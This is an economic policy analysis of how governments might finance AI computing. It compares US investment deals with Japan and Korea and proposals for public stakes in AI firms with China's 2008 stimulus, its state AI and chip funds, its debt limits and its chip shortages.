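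Under the memorandum Japan signed in September 2025, the president chooses projects from a list prepared by a committee under the commerce secretary. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. The two countries split the cash from each project equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, and after that the United States takes 90%. Japan can refuse to fund a project, but the president may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. AI is one of the permitted fields, along with energy, chips, minerals and shipbuilding.

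South Korea obtained more protection. Of its $350 billion pledge, only $200 billion is cash for projects the president selects. It does not have to pay more than $20 billion of that in any year, because larger payments could weaken its currency. The other $150 billion is for shipbuilding and includes loans and guarantees.

The sums paid are much smaller than the pledges. In February 2026 the American and Japanese governments named their first three projects, worth about $36 billion. One of them, a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio, is meant largely for AI data centers. A second group in March, mostly reactors and gas plants, brought the total to about $109 billion, or a fifth of the $550 billion pledge. These are the projects' full expected costs, and builders draw the money over several years as work proceeds. Japan's negotiator had said that only 1 or 2% of the pledge would be direct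 investment, with the rest in loans and guarantees.

South Korea's finance minister said in January 2026 that the country's payments were unlikely to begin in the first half of the year. Under the yearly cap, South Korea could pay at most $20 billion in cash by the end of 2026, a tenth of its cash pledge.

The pledges also depend on the tariff threat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them. Trump kept separate tariffs on cars and other goods, which matter greatly to both countries. But a later president or another court ruling could remove that pressure before most of the money arrives.

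### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

By June 2026 the government held stakes in about 20 companies, according to the Cato Institute, and politicians had begun to discuss taking stakes in AI developers too. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint board members and pay dividends to Americans.

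Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting a public stake to officials since early 2025. They discussed companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns used for things such as payments to households (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

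Sacks, who had left the administration, argued that public ownership would help a government use AI for surveillance and censorship. He warned of "a CCP-style social credit system", a reference to the Chinese Communist Party. Free-market critics called the Sanders plan an unconstitutional seizure of property. Lichtenberg objected that taxpayers would be buying into companies that lose billions of dollars a year. Wilkins and Tucker defended public stakes as a way to give citizens a say over AI, though they criticized Trump for making his deals with almost no public debate.

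Neither plan would by itself pay for more computing. If a company is worth $1 trillion, the Sanders tax would give the public $500 billion in shares but give the company no money to build with. It could also slow construction, since investors who had just lost half their holding might hesitate to put in more. Trump's version would not fund construction either, because dividends for households would come out of cash that the company could otherwise spend on data centers. A government adds capacity only when it buys new shares from the company, as the US government did with Intel, and it needs money that Congress has appropriated to do so.

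A government with enough voting shares could still make companies reserve computing for public work or combine their efforts, which may be worth more in an emergency than another grant program. But a president would need either a new law or the companies' agreement to acquire those shares. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expired in 1953.

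The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if investors abandoned the two companies, the government should fully nationalize them and turn them into public laboratories. It could probably buy them cheaply at that point, but it would also take over their running costs. In its own documents, OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, five times the president's whole request for federal AI research that year. Congress would have to appropriate money every year to cover such losses.

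## China's 2008 stimulus

On 5 November 2008 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, approved 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion) of investment to counter the global financial crisis. By mid-December planners had allocated the first 100 billion yuan without a vote by the national legislature. The program shows how fast a state-directed economy can move. It relied mostly on borrowing that did not appear in any government budget, and the borrowing continued long after the crisis.

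### The 4 trillion yuan

The government announced the program on Sunday, 9 November. Economic growth had slowed from 10.6% in the first quarter to 9% in the third, but exports were still rising. Exports fell in November for the first time in seven years, so China's leaders acted before the worst figures came out.

The headline sum equaled 12.5% of China's GDP in 2008. It was to be spent by the end of 2010, at a rate of about 6% of GDP a year. According to the Australian Treasury's *China's stimulus package* (2011), infrastructure made up 72% of the plan. That included 1.5 trillion yuan for projects such as railways, roads, airports and power grids, and 1 trillion yuan to rebuild the area of Sichuan province destroyed by an earthquake in May. Technology and industrial restructuring received 370 billion yuan.

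Some of this money was not new. The government had apparently already committed the earthquake money, as the economist Barry Naughton points out in *Understanding the Chinese Stimulus Package*, his spring 2009 account of the program's first months. Without it, the program comes to 3 trillion yuan, or about 9% of GDP.

The central government also paid for less than a third of the total. Five days after the announcement, Mu Hong, a senior planning official, told reporters that the central government would contribute 1.18 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *China planner offers details on 4 trillion yuan stimulus package* (2008). Local governments and businesses were to provide the other 2.82 trillion.

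### From a party document to a building site

Along with the public announcement, the Communist Party sent its officials a secret order, Central Document No. 18. It called for 100 billion yuan of extra central investment before the end of the year and for banks to lend in support. Naughton thinks sending the order through party channels mattered because it signaled to officials far from Beijing that they could override the usual obstacles to spending.

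On 10 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, held an emergency meeting and urged other agencies to "make every second count". By the next evening, leaders in Shandong province and in Wugong, a rural county in Shaanxi, were meeting to discuss how to win projects.

The planners named six kinds of project they wanted and told each province roughly how much it might get. Within a month, 18 provinces had proposed projects worth 25 trillion yuan, about four-fifths of China's GDP. Many of the projects had already been waiting for approval, and provinces lost nothing by asking. The planners checked that projects matched the six categories and that the preparatory work was complete. They then gave each province a lump sum, whereas the American CHIPS office later negotiated over individual projects. By late February 2009, the planners had allocated a second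 installment of 130 billion yuan, nearly three-quarters of it to local governments.

Local governments still had too little money. The central government expected them to contribute 600 billion yuan by the end of 2009, but they estimated they had about 300 billion. A 1994 law also barred them from running deficits. Beijing could have borrowed the money itself, but this would have raised its own debt and required approval from the National People's Congress, the legislature (Bai, Hsieh and Song, *The Long Shadow of China's Fiscal Expansion*, 2016). Beijing issued 200 billion yuan of bonds on behalf of local governments. For most of the rest, it let them borrow through financing companies.

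A local government financing company is a firm that a local government owns and uses to borrow for public projects. Suppose a city wants to build a ring road. It transfers a plot of land to its financing company, which borrows from a bank against the land and pays the builders. The city has not borrowed in its own name, so it has not broken the law and its budget shows no deficit. The bank lends because it expects the city to rescue the company if necessary.

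These financing companies existed before 2008, but regulators had restricted them. The banking regulator relaxed its rules informally during the winter and publicly encouraged the companies in March 2009. The government also weakened a rule requiring 20 to 35% of a project's funding to be capital rather than debt, by letting special long-term loans count as capital. A local government could then start building with very little money of its own. The number of financing companies that sold bonds doubled by 2010, and in 2013 state auditors counted 7,170 financing companies in all.

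### How the government made banks lend

Chinese regulators set lending quotas for banks, and bank officials are under pressure to meet them. *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus* (Cong, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports that the quotas rose from 4.9 trillion yuan in 2008 to almost 10 trillion in 2009. The central bank also cut the share of deposits that large banks must keep in reserve from 17.5% to 15.5%, which freed 2 yuan for lending from every 100 yuan of deposits. It made a bigger cut for smaller banks. The benchmark interest rate on one-year loans fell from 7.47% to 5.31%.

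Political pressure added to this. Naughton quotes the governor of Guangxi, a southern region, urging local officials to draw on the banks' "enthusiasm for disbursing loan funds". Loan officers could reasonably conclude that no one would punish them for a bad loan that supported the plan.

Banks made 1.62 trillion yuan of new loans in January 2009, according to ICBC's *China Reports 1.39 Trillion Yuan of New Loans in January* (2010). By the end of March they had lent 4.6 trillion, which was more than the stimulus program was meant to spend in over two years and 35 times the central government's investment money for that quarter. New loans for the whole year came to 9.6 trillion yuan, nearly 30% of the previous year's GDP. The government had announced a minimum of 5 trillion, according to Business Recorder's *China's foreign exchange reserves, bank loans jump in 2009* (2010).

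Banks would have made many of these loans anyway. They lent about 5.3% of a year's GDP in a normal first quarter and 15.3% in the first quarter of 2009, so the stimulus added credit worth roughly 10% of GDP in three months.

Cong and colleagues cite an estimate that banks lent 4.7 trillion yuan more than usual in 2009. Less than half of this, 2.3 trillion, went to the financing companies, while 1.4 trillion went to the residential sector and 1 trillion to other borrowers. A government that wanted only data centers would also get much unrelated lending if it used the same method. The central bank began to tighten in January 2010, when it raised reserve requirements for the first time since June 2008.

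### The US Recovery Act of 2009

The United States responded to the same crisis with the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. The Congressional Research Service's *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 (P.L. 111-5)* gives its history. Members introduced the bill on 26 January 2009, and President Obama signed it 22 days later. The House had passed an earlier stimulus bill of about $60 billion in September 2008, but President Bush threatened to veto it and a similar bill failed in the Senate. China decided on its stimulus 51 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and the United States enacted its law 155 days after the collapse.

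| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 5 November 2008 | 17 February 2009 |
| Headline size | 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion) | $787 billion |
| Share of 2008 GDP | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Approval by the legislature | None before spending began | 60–38 in the Senate, 246–183 in the House |
| Main use | Infrastructure, 72% | Tax cuts and aid to states and households, about two-thirds |
| Main source of money | Bank loans to local financing companies | Federal borrowing |

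The American stimulus did not move slowly overall. By the end of 2009, the government had delivered $263 billion in payments and tax cuts, a third of the total, according to the president's Council of Economic Advisers (2010). As in 2020, tax cuts and aid to state governments came first.

Construction was much slower. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Recovery Act Third Quarterly Report* (2010) puts the law's investment outlays at $6 billion by the end of June 2009 and $55 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP, by the end of March 2010. The government had obligated another $128 billion, and it often repays builders after they finish a stage, so the outlays understate the work under way.

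China's investment in non-residential structures, such as roads, railways and factories, rose from 16% of GDP in 2008 to 18% in 2009 and 20% in 2010. These figures include private buildings, so they are not exactly comparable with the American ones, but the difference is too large for private buildings to explain. China's advantage was in building things, since both governments could send out the first money within weeks.

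### The debt outside the budget

China's published budgets appear to account for only a quarter of the program. Bai and colleagues estimated that central and local budget spending in 2009 and 2010 was about 1.07 trillion yuan higher than it would have been if each type of spending had kept its usual share of GDP. The official deficit rose by only 0.6% of GDP.

The paper finds the rest in the accounts of the financing companies. If those companies' debt for public projects had stayed constant as a share of GDP, it would have been 3.6 trillion yuan lower by the end of 2010. The two amounts total about 4.6 trillion yuan, 15% more than the government had announced. In 2009, about 90% of the companies' borrowing for these projects came from bank loans.

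The stimulus ended in 2010, but the companies kept borrowing. Bai and colleagues estimate that the companies' debt rose from less than 6 trillion yuan in 2008 to about 45 trillion in 2015, around two-thirds of that year's GDP. The later figure is uncertain because most of the companies do not publish accounts. The economists had data on the roughly 1,700 that sold bonds and assumed the sizes of the others followed a standard statistical pattern, with a few large companies and many small ones.

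Only about half of the 45 trillion was for public projects. Local officials had found they could also use the financing companies to support businesses they favored. One Beijing company that owned the 2008 Olympic stadium also held large stakes in a bank and a carmaker. In 2014 and 2015 the financing companies spent about 11% of GDP a year, mostly on commercial projects. By then investment had risen about 5 percentage points since 2008, to 48% of GDP, probably the highest share in the world.

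The central government repeatedly tried to stop this borrowing. It tightened the rules in 2010 and 2012. In 2014 it let provinces sell their own bonds and ordered them to stop borrowing through the companies. But when growth slowed in 2015, it told banks to keep lending to the companies.

### Which firms got the loans

Cheap credit does the most good when it reaches firms that can use it well. Cong and colleagues studied whether it did so in China by matching confidential records from the country's 19 largest banks, which made about 80% of bank loans to firms, to data on manufacturers. Firms that borrow more may have better prospects, so they compared firms whose existing banks had expanded lending a lot with firms whose banks had expanded it less. Chinese firms rarely change banks, and 95% of new loans came from a bank the firm had used before, so how much a firm could borrow depended partly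 on how much its existing banks expanded lending.

Before 2009, the more productive firms' borrowing rose most when banks expanded lending. The stimulus reversed this pattern. When their banks expanded lending equally, state-owned firms' borrowing rose 38% more than private firms' did, although state-owned firms were less productive on average. Among private firms, credit also shifted toward the less productive ones. Lending did not immediately return to its earlier pattern when the stimulus ended.

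State ownership of the banks does not seem to explain this. Banks with a larger state share did not expand their lending more than others. Cong and colleagues think lenders preferred state-owned firms because they expected the government to rescue those firms in a recession.

Ho, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Distortion in Credit Allocation*, put more of the blame on government direction. Their evidence comes from loans by only one bank, a large state-owned one. It cut interest rates more for state-owned firms than for comparable private ones, even though the state-owned firms defaulted more often. The bank showed no such preference in a less regulated type of lending, which suggests that policy pressure was the cause.

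Economists disagree about whether private firms lost credit overall. Huang, Pagano and Panizza, in *Local Crowding Out in China*, compared cities and found that private firms cut investment more where local governments had borrowed more. Bai and colleagues found that firms other than the financing companies received a growing share of banks' money, because banks reduced their holdings of central bank bonds and similar assets. Both findings can be true, since private firms in heavily indebted cities could have lost credit while total lending to firms grew.

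Bai and colleagues also suggest that poor use of capital may have permanently lowered China's growth. Maurice Obstfeld, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed with most of their analysis but called the evidence for this link thin. He thought the slowdown was too sharp for local borrowing to be its main cause. Linda Tesar of the University of Michigan pointed out that the paper's data on how productively firms used capital had a gap from 2008 to 2010, the years of the stimulus. There is strong evidence that credit went to weaker firms, but how much this reduced China's growth is unknown.

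### The case for the stimulus

China's economic growth fell to about 6% a year in early 2009. It recovered to 7.9% in the second quarter and 8.9% in the third, according to China Daily (2010), while the United States and Europe were in deep recessions. Growth reached 10.3% in 2010, according to the People's Bank of China's *China Monetary Policy Report, Quarter Four, 2010* (2011). VoxChina's *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus* cites a study that attributes close to 90% of 2009 growth to investment.

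Loan records give more direct evidence of the stimulus's effects than growth figures, which can't show what would have happened without it. Cong and colleagues found that firms with easier access to credit invested and hired more. For each extra 1% of credit, a firm's workforce grew by about 0.3%. So the lending kept people in work, though the same loans might have supported more jobs if they had been distributed differently.

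When Bai and colleagues presented their paper, the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman asked what the alternative to the stimulus was. He argued that it was wasteful if better firms would have invested the money, but that a mediocre railway was better than idle workers if nobody would have. Chang-Tai Hsieh, a co-author, replied that they were criticizing the borrowing system that outlasted the spending of 2009 and 2010, not the spending itself.

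The stimulus achieved its immediate aim, but its speed caused problems later, when the government could not close the funding channels it had opened.

### Could China do the same for AI?

A program of the same size relative to China's economy would total about 17.5 trillion yuan today, or roughly $2.5 trillion. That is more than three times what the four biggest-spending American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. China has much more debt than in 2008, but its leaders can still set quotas, approve projects in bulk and tell banks to lend.

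Governments would find it harder to turn the money into computing. The 2008 program mostly needed cement, steel and labor, which China had plenty of, and the crisis had left many of its workers and factories idle. Investment in machinery and equipment did not rise as a share of GDP in 2009 and 2010, according to Bai and colleagues. An AI data center is mostly equipment, and Berg and Ho put hardware at 80% of their project's budget.

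American export controls stop China from freely buying the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. With supply limited, more lending to data center builders would mostly raise chip prices, as a sudden large American order would. China's demand affected world markets even in 2009, and Obstfeld notes that raw material prices recovered with the stimulus. But mining companies were free to sell China more copper, while American chip companies need their government's permission to sell it advanced chips.

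The 2008 method would suit the parts of an AI program that resemble ordinary infrastructure, such as power plants, transmission lines and data center buildings. These take years to build in many countries, so building them quickly would be an advantage if chips later became available. A familiar risk is that provinces competing for projects would have an incentive to propose data centers whether or not they had chips or customers for them.

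Banks would probably also favor state-owned firms, as they did in 2009, even though several of China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are private. The stimulus-era plan for the electronics industry also tended to favor state firms. It envisaged 600 billion yuan for faster internet, mobile and digital television networks, and Naughton expected state-run corporations to provide most of that money. Beijing could name private AI companies as priority borrowers, but a loan officer would still have to judge whether the state would rescue them if they failed.

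## China's state funds for AI and chips

Most of the public money China has openly set aside for AI is in state investment funds that buy shares in companies. These funds are small compared with China's 2008 stimulus, and the main one for AI has invested slowly. China's leaders could raise far more by selling government bonds or by using policy banks, which are state-owned banks that lend for government aims and raise money by selling their own bonds. In October 2025, policy banks put 500 billion yuan into projects in about a month.

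### The national AI fund

In January 2025, China's government set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion, or 0.04% of the country's GDP) under the guidance of the industry and finance ministries (Cao, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*). The four American companies with the largest AI budgets planned to spend that much every four and a half days in 2026.

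Zhang (2025) reports that all 60 billion yuan in the AI fund came from the third national chip fund, so adding the two funds' totals counts the AI money twice. Nineteen state shareholders, including the finance ministry and six large state-owned banks, had created the chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan. That is 0.25% of GDP, slightly larger relative to the economy than the American CHIPS Act. At the end of 2024 the chip fund also committed 164 billion yuan to two other funds. Including the AI fund's share, nearly two-thirds of its capital has to pass through another fund before it reaches a company.

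In October 2026 an industry ministry official said the AI fund had invested in several good projects. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists the three direct investments disclosed so far, all in leading model developers. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling AI, which makes video models. It also joined a funding round for Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

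Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) gives a longer list of about 16 investments, compiled from company registers and press reports. They total roughly 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of the fund, after 21 months, though the true total may be higher because some deals have no public price. At an even pace over its 13-year life, the fund would have invested about 8 billion yuan by then. Its pace is slow for an emergency, but not far behind an ordinary schedule.

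The money probably made little difference to DeepSeek. The Information reports that the company's first funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, so the state fund supplied less than 2% of it. Officials had presented the fund as money for early-stage projects, but the round valued DeepSeek at 350 billion yuan. The government may have been more interested in owning a small stake in an important company than in financing its growth.

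### Announced, paid in and invested

A Chinese fund's announced size is the amount its backers plan or promise to contribute. Its paid-in capital is the amount they have transferred to the fund, and only part of that may have reached companies. The two amounts can differ widely. For example, the internet regulator and the finance ministry started the older China Internet Investment Fund in January 2017 with a planned size of 100 billion yuan, and its backers had paid in 30.1 billion by October 2026, according to Sina.

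| Fund | Created | Announced size, billion yuan | Paid in, billion yuan | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Internet Investment Fund | January 2017 | 100 | 30.1 | 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI |
| China Mobile's industry fund | 2022 | 26 | Not reported | 58 projects, about 43 of them in AI and related fields |
| Third national chip fund | May 2024 | 344 | Banks' share due over ten years | 60 billion yuan committed to the AI fund, 164 billion to two others |
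| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 | 60, according to Zhang | About 5.4 billion yuan traced |

Zhang's figure for the AI fund may be the amount its partners have pledged rather than the amount they have paid, since a fund's registered size normally includes money they still owe.

The national venture capital guidance fund has the largest announced total. According to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, officials said in March 2025 that it would bring in $138 billion, or about 1 trillion yuan, over 20 years from local governments and private firms. That averages 50 billion yuan a year for all the technologies the fund covers. The central government itself is contributing 100 billion yuan.

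Cities and provinces run many funds of their own. Song (2026) reports in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* that Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026. In June, nine companies owned by the city of Beijing and one of its districts set up a 22 billion yuan fund that will run for 15 years. Only part of it will go to AI, because it covers advanced industry in general and the reform of state-owned companies. 姚 (2026) lists both this fund and a 1 billion yuan fund in Wuhan for AI and robots in *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金*.

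Shanghai's method shows why these figures are hard to add up. In January 2026 the city's funds for chips, AI and medicine chose 17 smaller funds to invest in. They planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan to these smaller funds, which had a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Choosing the smaller funds had taken six months, and their managers still had to find companies to invest in.

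In July 2026 China Life, a state-owned company and the country's largest life insurer, also said it would form a 5 billion yuan chip fund with a sister company (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

The guidance fund's plan depends on attracting other investors, but most of them are now linked to the state. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites data showing that state-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. In December 2026 the industry ministry still hoped that the AI fund would draw in more outside money (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). Much of that would probably come from other state bodies, which would raise the headline total without adding much private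 money.

Some cities also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025, and Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year. Vouchers can work quickly because the company has already found the machines it needs. They help small developers compete for those machines but don't add more in the short run.

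### Waste, corruption and the bets that paid off

China had two national chip funds before the current one, with 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. The government hoped they would raise the country's self-sufficiency in chips to 40% in 2020 and 70% in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China met only about 16% of the country's demand in 2020, and foreign companies owned many of those factories.

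Some of the spending on chips in those years went badly wrong. Wuhan Hongxin, a company founded in 2017 with the backing of a district government, promised a factory costing 128 billion yuan. Its founders had little experience with chips. The company ran out of money in 2020 and closed without producing any chips commercially. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the president and several managers of the national fund. In 2025, a court gave the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group whose subsidiaries the fund had backed, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes.

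Defenders of the funds can argue that they made China less dependent on foreign chipmakers. The national funds invested in the memory maker YMTC and in SMIC, which manufactures most of Huawei's AI chips. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips in 2022, China could turn to SMIC, even though it was years behind TSMC. That benefit matters a great deal to a government preparing for a technology conflict, but it does not appear in a fund's accounts.

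Some of the state's investments have also succeeded commercially. According to Sina, 36 of the China Internet Investment Fund's 100 companies had listed on a stock exchange by October 2026. The fund led a 600 million yuan investment round in the speech technology company Unisound in 2018, and Unisound listed in Hong Kong in 2025. It first invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2022, and Unitree's shares rose by as much as 629% on their first day of trading in 2026. These listings show that state managers sometimes choose well when they have years to wait, but they don't establish that the fund made a good return, because they leave out what it paid and how much it lost on other companies.

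*People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the IMF's yearly review of the economy, estimates that China's industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year in subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. It also estimates that these policies lower GDP by about 2% by sending resources to the wrong firms. Chinese officials told the IMF that the subsidies were smaller. The 4% estimate leaves out cheap equity from state funds, so it is of little help in judging whether the AI fund itself is a good investment.

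### How the legislature approves borrowing

The state funds rely mainly on capital from ministries and state companies. For a much larger AI program, the central government would probably borrow. The National People's Congress must approve the government's formal budget, the deficit and ceilings on government debt. The congress has nearly 3,000 members, meets for about a week each March and has never rejected a budget.

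If an emergency arose between the annual March sessions of the congress, its Standing Committee could change the budget or approve more borrowing. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months.

The Standing Committee used this power on 24 October 2023, after floods had damaged parts of northern China in July and August and while the economy was weak. It approved 1 trillion yuan of extra central government bonds, equal to 0.8% of GDP, according to *China to issue $137 billion sovereign debt to support economy*. Xinhua's *China's new govn't bonds to lay foundation for economic well-being* (2023) reports that the decision raised the planned deficit from 3% to about 3.8% of GDP. HSBC economists Jiang and Xin (2023) called the move unusual in *China Policy Watch*.

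The finance ministry planned to sell all the bonds by the end of the year. Local governments were to use half the money in 2023 and half in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China to issue additional government bonds to support disaster relief* (2023). South China Morning Post's *China's 1 trillion yuan sovereign debt plan offers positive growth implications* reports that the central government would pay the interest and principal, so the program would not add to local debt. By February 2024, planners had assigned the whole trillion to about 15,000 projects. Officials took nearly three months after the floods to propose the bonds, the legislature took five days to approve them, and officials took almost four more months to choose the projects.

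Beijing can also sell special treasury bonds, which pay for a stated purpose and usually do not count toward the official deficit. In June 2007 the Standing Committee approved 1.55 trillion yuan of them, nearly 6% of GDP, to buy foreign currency for a new sovereign wealth fund. In 2020 the government sold 1 trillion yuan of these bonds to fund its pandemic response. Since 2024 it has sold very long-term special bonds every year, partly for projects in national strategy and security, and officials could easily describe AI data centers as serving both purposes.

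In November 2024 the legislature's Standing Committee raised the limit on local government debt by 6 trillion yuan, 100 times the size of the national AI fund, so that local governments could replace hidden debts with official bonds. These bonds did not add to total borrowing, but the legislature clearly can approve a sum of that size in one meeting.

### Policy banks

Policy banks let the government pay for projects without a budget vote. They can supply the part of a project's cost that ordinary banks will not lend.

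Suppose a city wants to build a 10 billion yuan data center, and the rules require 20% of the cost to be capital rather than debt. The city needs 2 billion yuan in capital but has only 1 billion. A policy bank's fund provides the other billion, and commercial banks lend the remaining 8 billion. The policy bank raises its share by selling bonds or borrowing cheaply from the central bank, so the money does not appear in the government's deficit.

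China used this method on a large scale in 2022, when pandemic lockdowns had slowed the economy. On 29 June the State Council told policy banks to raise 300 billion yuan for infrastructure. The banks had put that sum into projects by the end of August, and the total reached 740 billion yuan by the end of October.

In 2025 the government repeated the program with 500 billion yuan and included AI among the permitted fields. The planning agency announced it on 29 September and reported a month later that the banks had put all the money into more than 2,300 projects. But Party leaders had first promised the program in April, so preparing it took longer than placing the money. The projects will cost about 7 trillion yuan in total, but that spending will be spread over several years, and some of them would have gone ahead without the program.

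| Program | Decision | Size, billion yuan | Share of GDP | How fast the money moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic special bonds | May 2020 | 1,000 | 1.0% | All bonds sold in two months |
| Policy-bank funds | June 2022 | 740 | 0.6% | All placed in projects in four months |
| Extra treasury bonds | October 2023 | 1,000 | 0.8% | All assigned to projects in four months |
| Policy-bank funds | September 2025 | 500 | 0.4% | All placed in projects in one month |
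| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 | 0.04% | About 9% traced to companies after 21 months |

The fast programs paid for projects that local governments had already prepared, as in 2008. The AI fund, by contrast, has to judge companies and negotiate a price for their shares. If Beijing wanted to multiply AI spending quickly, it would probably use the policy banks first and ask the Standing Committee to approve bonds at its next meeting.

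### Debt, land and weak prices

How much more China can borrow depends on what counts as government debt. The official figure, which covers the central government and the acknowledged debts of local governments, was about 68.5% of GDP in 2025, well below the G20 average, according to Yicai's *China's Government Debt Hits USD13.9 Trillion in 2025*. The IMF projects about 75% for 2026, or 135% including off-budget borrowing, mostly by local financing companies. Continuum Economics' *China* cites a third IMF measure, which includes some of this off-budget debt, at 107%.

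Chinese officials object to the widest measure because many of the financing companies run real businesses. The IMF concedes that its figure probably includes some non-government activity. But lenders have long expected local governments to rescue these companies. A sudden program that relied on the companies again would add to debts that Beijing is trying to shrink.

Local governments also have less income than they did in 2008. They raise money by selling land-use rights, mostly to housing developers, and the property market has been shrinking for four years. By the IMF's figures, their net income from land sales fell from 2.4% of GDP in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025. They would struggle to pay their share of new data centers, which is one reason the policy banks provide project capital.

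Falling prices make existing debt larger relative to GDP than it would otherwise be. At the end of 2025, China's debt on the IMF's widest measure was 126.6% of GDP. The IMF expects output to grow by 4.5% in 2026 while prices across the economy fall by 0.7%, so GDP in yuan would grow by 3.8%. Without any new borrowing, the debt ratio would fall to 122.0% (126.6 ÷ 1.038). If prices rose by 2% instead, GDP in yuan would grow by 6.6% and the ratio would fall to 118.8%. Weak prices therefore leave the debt ratio about three percentage points higher after a single year, a difference several times what an AI program on the scale of Apollo would add.

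Banks are also under strain. Their net interest margin, roughly the gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay depositors, was down to about 1.4% in late 2025. Banks build up capital from profits, so making many low-interest loans to data centers would leave them with less protection against bad debts. In 2025 the finance ministry and state-owned companies put 520 billion yuan of capital into four large state banks, almost nine times the size of the AI fund.

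These limits still leave room for more spending on AI. The IMF expects the government to run a deficit of about 14% of GDP in 2026 on its widest measure, so spending an extra 1% of GDP on AI would add little. But a program as large as the 2008 stimulus would raise the widest measure of debt from 135% of GDP to almost 150%.

### Why China is unlikely to lose its lenders suddenly

China's government could still borrow at low interest in 2025 despite its large debts, with a yield of about 1.8% on its ten-year bonds. The IMF judges the risk of a government debt crisis to be moderate and thinks China still has some fiscal space.

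The main reason is that China borrows from its own people and institutions. The country saves about 42% of its GDP each year, and much of that money goes into bank deposits. The state owns or controls most of the large banks, which can use the deposits to buy government bonds. Claims on the government make up only about a quarter of the banking system's assets, so the banks have room to buy more. The government also holds deposits worth a third of GDP.

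Capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money abroad, keep much of those savings in the country. A Chinese resident can normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Investors can sell government bonds and buy shares or property instead, but they will find it hard to move large sums into dollars. Foreigners hold little of the debt, and only a small part is in foreign currency, so a fall in the yuan would not make it much harder to repay.

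The controls do not stop all outflows. The IMF reports large outflows since mid-2024, driven by weak growth, trade disputes and higher interest rates abroad. Lenders could also stop lending to the financing companies long before they lost confidence in Beijing. The companies' debts fall due after about three years on average, compared with seven for official debt, and the companies borrow more from lenders outside the banking system. If Beijing had to rescue them during an AI program, it would take on their debt and the program's at the same time.

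China could therefore borrow too much without any warning from the bond market. The damage would more likely appear slowly, as weak growth, low returns for savers and repeated bailouts.

### Does China run out of chips before money?

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

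Cottier and Bye had no access to the site, so they measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the servers could use. They assumed that Huawei filled the buildings with chips it had sold four months earlier, and estimated that the site held about 113,000 Huawei chips, almost all of them Ascend 910Cs. These match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, although the true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000. Even the highest estimate is only an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

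The site's cost suggests that money is not the main problem. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the cost so far at $6.4 billion, or roughly 43 billion yuan. The estimate is about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so it probably uses a standard rate rather than Huawei's actual spending. As a rough guide, a site 14 times as large would match Colossus 2 and cost about 600 billion yuan, or 0.4% of China's GDP. China's policy banks put nearly that much into projects in October 2025.

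Such a site would also need about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips. Huawei had sold a total of 907,000 by the end of March 2026. If the government had seized all of them, it could have matched only about three-fifths of Colossus 2.

Huawei can't easily make more AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, fast memory beside the processor, which China can't buy freely because of American export controls. Demand in China is already so high that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

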